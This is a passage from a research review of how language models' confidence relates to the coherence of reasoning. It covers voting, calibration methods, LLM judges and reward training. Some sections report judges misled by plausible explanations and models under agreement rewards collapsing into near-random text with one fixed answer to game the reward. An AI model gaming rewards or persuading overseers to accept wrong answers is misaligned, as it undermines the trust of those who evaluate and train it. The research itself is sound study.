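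So a wrong answer after reasoning is more likely to come with high agreement. But there are also fewer wrong answers with reasoning, and the share of problems on which less than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the mathematics set, these effects roughly cancelled out, and voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning. Althoubi did not rate the traces, so the matching errors might come from similar coherent arguments or from another cause, such as the same calculation error.

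Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident traces on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a simple majority vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning on, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be wrong.

### Asking other models

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% by chance). Shared errors were more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

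In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen had calculated an expected rate of about 2% from how often pairs of models failed together. Because the models all failed only 17 problems, a few faulty answer keys could account for much of the difference.

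Even models that differ more may not help much, as a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes clear. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that lowering the correlation helped little when they used probes to read 15 models' judgments from their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both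 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

A second model can also overrule a correct majority. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counted both the errors that overruling the majority fixed and the errors it introduced. It found that another model's reasoning can improve a weaker model, but it found no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

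### Restarting a trace partway through

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, test how reliably each trace leads to its answer. They cut the finished trace after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. If both versions of the trace give the same answer, that answer gets more weight in the vote. In one variant of the method, it counts eight times as much as an answer that only one version gives.

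Each of five reasoning models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones on all four benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones on olympiad-level science problems, and 95.5% and 61.7% on AIME.

This difference can reverse a wrong majority. Take the model that is wrong in 70 of 100 traces, always with the same answer, and suppose the science figures apply. About 20 of the 30 right answers come back (30 × 0.660), but only about 16 of the 70 wrong ones (70 × 0.223). The pairs that contain one of each answer cancel out, so the right answer wins. In general, with only two possible answers and many samples, it wins if its share of the traces is above

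r_W / (r_C + r_W),

where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. Here the threshold is 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary vote. In practice the threshold will often be higher, because right answers come back less often on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

In 15 of the 20 combinations, the method was better than the alternatives at ranking right traces above wrong ones for the same problem, with an AUROC usually around 0.7. It typically matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens. Gains beyond that accuracy were modest. For example, Ministral3-14B reached 61.6% on AIME with one version of the method, compared with 57.6% for ordinary voting. When a single answer was already nearly as good as a vote, as with Nemotron3-30B on AIME, the method used more tokens than it saved.

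Part of the difference can be explained without a restart, because wrong answers are often scattered and a second attempt is less likely to repeat the same one. Still, if a model had locked in its hypothesis in the first few tokens, as Hiremath and Hiremath propose, it should reproduce wrong answers about as reliably as right ones. Instead, these models often abandoned a wrong answer with three quarters of the trace already written. A coherent mistake is probably more likely to persist. If the trace about the Sun stopped after "the hottest weather arrives in July", most continuations would probably still give July as the answer.

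### Asking about rival answers

Another approach is to check whether the model is just as confident in a different answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models are suggestible, meaning that when a model has little information about a topic, seeing a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. For example, it might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

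Their method, DINCO, uses this inconsistency to correct the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question and then produces rival answers, called distractors.
2. It rates each answer in a separate prompt, so that it can't adjust the ratings to add up to 100%.
3. A small language model checks how the answers relate. Distractors that repeat each other, or that don't contradict the original answer, count for less.
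4. The confidence in the original answer is divided by the weighted total for all the answers, unless that total is below 1.
5. The result is averaged with the agreement between several sampled answers.

Suppose a model gives July a confidence of 0.95, January 0.75 and June 0.20. These add up to 1.90, and dividing by that total lowers the confidence in July to 0.50. If four out of five samples have July as the answer, the final confidence is (0.50 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.65.

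Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO, using five distractors and five samples, with agreement over ten samples and with the probability of "yes" when the model is asked if its answer is right:

| Model and questions | ECE: "yes" | ECE: agreement | ECE: DINCO | AUROC: "yes" | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
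| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

Dividing by the total can only lower a model's confidence, which would reduce the ECE of any overconfident model. But the AUROC improved too, so DINCO also separated right answers from wrong ones better. More sampling did not make up for the lack of distractors for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where agreement over 100 samples was still less well calibrated than DINCO with its budget of ten.

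The results are weaker without token probabilities. On GPT-4.1, a version that does not need them had an ECE of 0.161, still better than agreement, but an AUROC of only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement. A simple vote would therefore be better for deciding which answers to check.

DINCO measures how coherent a model's probabilities are across rival claims, whatever the reasoning behind them. It works because total confidence across those claims tends to be higher on questions that the model gets wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that this difference should disappear when a model firmly believes a misconception. For example, if the model assigns 0.95 to July and 0.03 to January, the total is below 1, so the correction leaves July at 0.95.

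## Coherent explanations written by someone else

When a model reads an explanation it didn't write, researchers can keep the answer the same and change only the explanation. This is a cleaner test of whether coherence raises confidence than studying the model's own trace. The results also matter in practice because developers already use models to grade other models' answers, in benchmarks and during training.

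### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. The proposed answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, which got 84 right and 96 wrong. The answers stayed the same while the explanations changed:

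| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain: a justification written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step: the trace written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive: the trace rewritten to win the reader over | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Contentless: general remarks that fit any image | 45.5% | 25.1% |
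| Mismatched: a trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The plain, step-by-step and persuasive explanations each lowered the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. The persuasive versions used 41 techniques, including compliments and threats, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification. The techniques with the most persuasive rhetoric misled the judges no more than the others did.

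Plausible explanations sometimes reversed even firm verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. With the contentless explanation, it accepted the answer 10% of the time and called it "definitely correct" 7% of the time.

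The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so Cai and colleagues separated their willingness to accept answers from their ability to tell right from wrong. If W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

- discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(R)
- criterion: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)], where a lower value means that the judge accepts more readily.

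At the average rates in the table, a plain explanation moves c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. When calculated separately for each judge, c shifted by −0.39 on average, and d′ did not clearly change. The explanations therefore made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, without clearly affecting how well they told the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the increase in right answers accepted nearly offset the increase in wrong ones.

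The judges answered only 52.1% of these questions correctly on their own, so they had some reason to rely on an explanation. Cai and colleagues therefore also used 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 77% when given a persuasive one, and the rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges. This effect is smaller than the one on the hard questions, but the judges had less reason to rely on an explanation here. Cai and colleagues didn't test the plain, step-by-step or contentless explanations on the easy questions.

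The judges also differed greatly in how explanations affected them. With a plain explanation, the share of wrong answers that InternVL3.5-8B rejected fell from 41.7% to 10.4%, while the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected rose from 61.5% to 67.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers, but explanations misled it on a separate set of questions. The judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, but asking them to reason before judging did not remove the effect. Telling them to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not with every judge.

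### What the contentless explanation shows

The contentless version made the judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't reassure them, and its content must matter. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for written mathematics, where a judge gave low scores to long traces with no useful content. However, the contentless version ended with a claim of only "moderate confidence", which may have made the judges a little more cautious.

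It is less clear that coherence is what matters in the content. Four people rated a sample of the explanations for coherence from 1 to 5. The step-by-step ones averaged 4.67 and the persuasive ones about 4.5, while the contentless and mismatched ones averaged 1.96 and 1.88. Although those last two scores are nearly the same, the judges rejected 45.5% of wrong answers when the explanation was contentless and 74.5% when it was mismatched. A likely reason is that the contentless text supports no answer, while the mismatched text supports a different one.

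The raters also scored something broader than narrative coherence. They judged whether the explanation "reads as reasoning for the candidate answer", which depends on both how well its parts connect and how well it supports the answer. The experiment could have separated the two by including a list of unconnected details that all favour the answer, like the remarks about beaches and fans in July. Without that version, it shows that a one-sided case for an answer makes judges more likely to accept it, but not that the case has to be coherent.

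### Breaking the flow of a trace

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, come closer to changing coherence alone. They took traces that Qwen3-8B had written for factual questions and added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The argument for the answer stayed intact, but the text no longer flowed. These are the shares of answers that five of the judges accepted, when 44.8% were actually right:

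| Judge | Answer only | With the trace | Irrelevant sentences at the start | Irrelevant sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, four irrelevant sentences at the start of the trace cancelled its whole effect. The supporting material was still there, so this is some of the best evidence that an explanation's coherence affects a model's verdict.

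However, the same sentences usually had a much smaller effect at the end, where they left the argument just as complete. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones too. A judge could reject a response that opens with random facts about astronomy simply because it looks broken. A better test would weaken the links between the steps without adding anything obviously out of place.

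Unedited traces had opposite effects on weak and strong judges. In another sample of 500 questions, Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. When the same model judged these answers, it accepted about 50% of the wrong ones without the trace and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the trace and 8% with it, but the trace also raised the share of correct answers it rejected from 9% to 44%.

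One trace that misled the weak judges was about the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It started with the wrong album for the song, followed by a plausible story about a fan called Amanda Kessel. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues suggest that such traces mislead because they can stay coherent after an early mistake.

Tu and colleagues' results may differ from Cai and colleagues' because a long trace often includes doubts and factual slips that a strong judge can notice, whereas Cai and colleagues' explanations were short and argued for one answer. When Tu and colleagues used traces from the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1, even the strong judges accepted more answers. They suspect that these traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this separately.

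### True statements and an unsupported conclusion

An account can also mislead when every statement in it is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of true posts about real news events. Each set made a rumour seem plausible without proving it. Before seeing the rumour, a model wrote what it thought had happened and rated its confidence. It then read the rumour and decided whether the posts supported it.

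Twelve of the 14 models accepted the 1,090 rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. The posts never said that everyone counted was a hostage, but the model's stated confidence was 0.88.

Hu and colleagues found that in 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported a confidence of at least 0.8 and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs. But the model gave this rating before it accepted the rumour, and the rating measured confidence in its own reading of the posts, not in the rumour. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting them was always unsupported but not always wrong.

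For one event, the models accepted 77.0% of the rumours when the posts were prepared with the full method, and 26.8% with the simplest of several simpler versions that drew on the same pool of true material. Individually true statements were therefore not enough to produce the high rate, and the way they fitted together probably mattered a great deal. But the versions could also differ in which facts they included and how strongly those facts suggested the rumour, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to coherence.

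Another test by Hu and colleagues also suggests that a post's effect depends on the surrounding account. In six models, removing the most influential post from a set weakened belief in the rumour more than removing a random one. But when they placed the same post among ordinary reports of the event, it didn't consistently strengthen belief.

Asking two small models to reason step by step made them wrongly accept more rumours. Another model, which read the posts along with reports from five models, still accepted more than half of the rumours, perhaps because all five reports relied on the same unsupported link.

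Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points when models were given the option to answer "uncertain" and warned that no single post directly established the claim. Some of that gain may come from the new option alone, since "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour.

### Scoring solutions and finding flaws

A reward model is trained to score answers, to guide another model's training or to pick the best of several attempts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the question. They removed the question, swapped it for another, changed its numbers, or cut some or all of the solution's steps.

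Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping it changed them more, and changing its numbers had the largest effect of the three, especially on school-level arithmetic. Cutting all the steps and leaving only the final answer also changed the scores greatly. Xu and colleagues then had reward models pick the best of several solutions, and measured how often the chosen one was right across four sets of mathematics problems:

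| What the reward model saw | Best of 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model | Best of 8 solutions by a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.7% | 24.0% |

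Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it follows from the question. The results only partly support this. A solution usually repeats the important facts and numbers from the question, so a reward model can often infer the question from the solution. Even so, removing the question reduced the gain from selecting among the smaller model's solutions from 10.4 points to 7.4.

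Changing a solution's score when the numbers in the question change may even be correct. If the question now mentions 12 apples instead of 8, the old solution is wrong and its score should fall. Xu and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its direction, so we can't tell from their results whether the scores fell. They also didn't shuffle the steps within a solution, which would have tested coherence more directly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two reward models reliably ignored changes in style but caught faults in logic inconsistently.

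Judges do better when asked to look for a flaw. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step of a sound solution with a plausible-looking step that didn't follow from the one before. All three judges caught 79.8% of these changes. Some changes were as small as a different number or operator, so fluent mathematical wording did not usually hide the error.

Omissions are harder to spot than contradictions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on flawed reasoning about images. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omitted premises. Human readers also found omissions hardest to spot. This matters for one-sided traces, whose main fault is often an omission.

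Judges can also be too strict with valid reasoning in an unfamiliar form. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), three open models wrongly rejected 76% to 85% of correct solutions that researchers had rewritten in valid but unusual ways. If the models were checking whether each step followed, the rewriting should have made little difference. Some of their apparent preference for coherence may therefore be a preference for familiar reasoning.

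### A model's own answer and someone else's

These experiments may not show how models become confident in their own answers. A judge gives a verdict such as "correct" instead of repeating the trace's answer, so answer conditioning cannot raise its confidence in the same way. The judge also has not given an earlier answer that could bias its verdict.

Models seem to favour answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models' confidence in the same multiple-choice answers, presented either as the model's earlier response or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher for the "own" answers by 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase such as "very high". For GPT-5.2,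 the corresponding differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

They asked about all four options in turn, so most of the answers attributed to the model were ones it might never have chosen. The four confidence figures for a question should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, they added up to between 135% and 243% for answers attributed to the user, and between 198% and 315% for those attributed to the model.

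The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the gap. The models' greater scepticism of the user is still notable because models often agree with users too readily.

That study didn't include explanations. Tu and colleagues included the trace and found a much smaller difference. When Qwen3-8B judged its own factual answers immediately after writing them, it accepted 61.4% of them. As an outside judge of the same kind of answers, it accepted 61.7% when it saw the traces too and 53.7% when it saw only the answers. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, with 71.5%, 70.9% and 60.2% in the same order. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 79.5%, 83.9% and 85.1%, so the trace didn't make that model more lenient in either role.

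Perhaps a model relies on who gave an answer mainly when it has little else to go on, and a trace outweighs that information. The difference could also come from the measures used, because a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same while confidence rises from 70% to 90%. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary a trace's coherence and its apparent author in the same experiment. For now, the results from judges make it more plausible that a one-sided explanation can raise a model's confidence in its own answer, but they give little indication of how large the effect is.

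### Human readers

People who read a model's explanation face much the same problem as a judge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were right. They saw each answer with an explanation but not the model's own confidence.

With the models' usual explanations, the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence scores taken from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the token probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

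Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least. Yet the AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, so the extra text raised trust without helping people recognize errors. The study doesn't show whether people trusted longer explanations because they seemed more coherent or because they took length as a sign of effort or knowledge.

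Most participants had little knowledge of the subjects. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with a model's help, they were about as accurate as the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered their confidence regardless of the explanation's length. In a simulation that kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust was better calibrated and more reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

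## Training that ties confidence to coherence, and training that separates them

Training a model on scores from a judge that favours confident, well-formed answers can teach it to write such answers whether or not they are right. Other training methods reward correct answers, agreement between answers or accurate confidence, and they affect calibration very differently.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

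In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence affects these scores. They added a random confidence rating from 0 to 10 to the end of each response in a standard test set. When two copies of a response differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the copy with a rating of 7 to 10 above the one with 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response in a pair had a high rating and the better one had a low rating, the models often scored the worse one higher.

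The trained models had a similar bias. On common-sense questions, two models gave a wide range of confidence ratings before RLHF and mostly high ones after it.

This bias concerns the stated confidence number, because the text was otherwise identical. But Cai and colleagues found that judges accept more answers, right or wrong, when the answers come with a plausible explanation. A reward model with both biases would train a model to write convincing explanations and to report high confidence, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other.

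Leng and colleagues tried two remedies, and both lowered the ECE compared with ordinary RLHF. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the ECE on school-level arithmetic by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. The second adjusts the score instead:

adjusted score = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

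Here r is the score of the response without its confidence rating, m is a running average of these scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence increases the reward for above-average responses and reduces it for below-average ones.

The second remedy can't teach a model to report 70% confidence. Its reward adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, s, so expected reward is highest when the model reports 100% for a response likely to score above average and 0% for any other. Both remedies also use human preferences or the reward model's scores to determine which responses should get high confidence. Where those favour a coherent mistake, the remedies would reward high confidence in it.

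### Rewards for the right answer alone

Developers often train reasoning models by checking the final answer instead of using a reward model. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward does not depend on the stated confidence or the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the AUROC was 0.50, so the model's confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ECE also equaled the error rate, which fits a model that reports about 100% confidence for every answer. On six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the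 ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that such training makes models more overconfident, but their results for stated confidence are mixed. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its long reasoning switched off. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4% and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.435 to 0.372. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, a smaller increase than in accuracy. However, its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, meaning its confidence was worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

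They also try to prove that a reward for correctness alone pushes a model to put all its probability on one trace. But the reward doesn't require this, because a model that spreads its probability over many correct traces also earns the maximum reward.

Reasoning training also changes what models write, but the changes don't always go with correct answers. In their 15,282 traces, Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in about 21% to 55% of reasoning models' traces, depending on the question set, and in 3% to 15% of ordinary models' traces. Reasoning models also considered alternatives much more often. But among a reasoning model's traces for the same problem, those that considered alternatives were only 4.8 percentage points more accurate than those that didn't.

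Reasoning models were no more likely than ordinary models to show certainty that matched the strength of their reasoning, a trait much more closely linked to correctness. On one set of mathematics problems, this match appeared in 66.1% of traces from reasoning models and 67.9% of those from ordinary models.

Rewards for correct answers can't be the only cause of the change in style. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined a version of the reasoning model OLMo-3 from before its reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate examples. It already corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for its ordinary counterpart. Self-correction still has some value, since on the mathematics problems reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of traces with a detected fault, and ordinary models from 17.8%.

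### Rewards for agreement

Many questions have no answer key, so some researchers use the majority answer from self-consistency instead. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

This worked well at first. Accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and with two of the three training sets it matched the accuracy from training on the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, so agreement was nearly perfect even though the traces were incoherent.

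A model that gives one answer to everything earns the maximum reward, so the collapse isn't surprising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a model that answers "July" in 70% of its traces would end up giving that answer in all of them.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another form of the collapse. The model's steps were correct, but its final answer didn't follow from them. It gave "0" because that was the answer that won agreement.

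The early gains are harder to explain, because a majority vote provides no useful information about a question the model usually gets wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training update combines many questions. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so what the model learns about that question comes mostly from the others. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

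Wrong labels mostly cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions have about 10 times the effect of one (the square root of 100), while a hundred in the same direction have 100 times the effect. Randomly flipping 30% of the correct labels shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its size but keeps its direction. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share according to length, penalizing the longest right responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update did not keep its original direction.

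They call errors that push in the same direction "coherent", which is a different sense from narrative coherence. The finding is still relevant to narrative coherence, because a reward that favours tidy explanations would do so on every question, and its mistakes could add up. They did not test such a reward, but rewards for confident answers and scores from a learned reward model, which also favour one kind of response throughout, did measurably worse than the correct labels.

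Their explanation covers individual updates rather than long training runs, and training on correct answers still gave better results in the end. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), rewards for agreement or for the model's own certainty failed under prolonged training in all but one of the models. The exception, a specialized mathematics model, remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own certainty.

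### Labels that fit together

A different method looks for coherence across thousands of judgments rather than between repeated answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization. It labels claims as true or false by searching for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × (how well the other labels predict each label) − (number of contradictions)

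The first part is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label after seeing all the others. The second counts simple conflicts, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. The number α sets the balance between them. The researchers then train the model on the labels it found.

The method's accuracy was close to that of training on correct labels. It was 77.0% versus 78.1% on judging solutions to school-level arithmetic problems, and 90.9% versus 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the method beat training on labels from human annotators, 68.0% to 65.5%.

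This is good evidence that coherence can indicate truth, because the method never saw the correct labels. But *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the pretrained model determines which labels count as coherent, so the method depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Judgments about thousands of different claims are also more independent of each other than the steps of one trace.

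The method fails when the model lacks that knowledge. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no way of knowing, its accuracy was no better than guessing. Without the check for contradictions, the method almost always gave every pair of responses the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. A misconception that fits well with everything else the model has learned could also survive. The study measured the accuracy of the labels, not calibration.

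### Rewarding the true probability

If the correct answers are known, a reward can encourage accurate confidence directly. Damani and colleagues had the model report a confidence q with its answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward:

reward = A − (q − A)²

A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. With probability p, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it is −q². The expected reward is therefore

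p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and reduces the reward for any other q, so reporting the true probability earns the highest reward. That reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 95% earns 0.36 − 0.35² = 0.24.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty also favours reporting the true probability, but using it instead of the squared error in the full reward would encourage deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.07 on average, while the absurd answer would score 0.

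Nothing in the formula refers to coherence. A model trained this way should use the coherence of a trace as a sign of truth only as far as coherent traces were more often right in training. These are the results after training on HotpotQA, with averages over six other question sets to test how well the effect carries over:

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
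|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability of the same model | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier for the same model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, rewarded for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

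The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large, and the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Coherent traces may be less reliable on unfamiliar questions than on the training questions, which would leave the model overconfident, but the study didn't test this.

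The new model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and the analysis alone could have improved calibration. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement came from the reward, not the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

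### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so training that makes them more common also raises average confidence, which needs to fall in an overconfident model. But they treat accuracy as fixed when they consider calibration error. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

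Their method divides each response into two parts, the reasoning with its answer and then the stated confidence. One reward depends on whether the answer is right and adjusts only how the model writes the first part. The other depends on how close the confidence is to a target and adjusts only how the model writes the second part. The target combines two results:

target = λ × (share of right answers in eight attempts) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if not)

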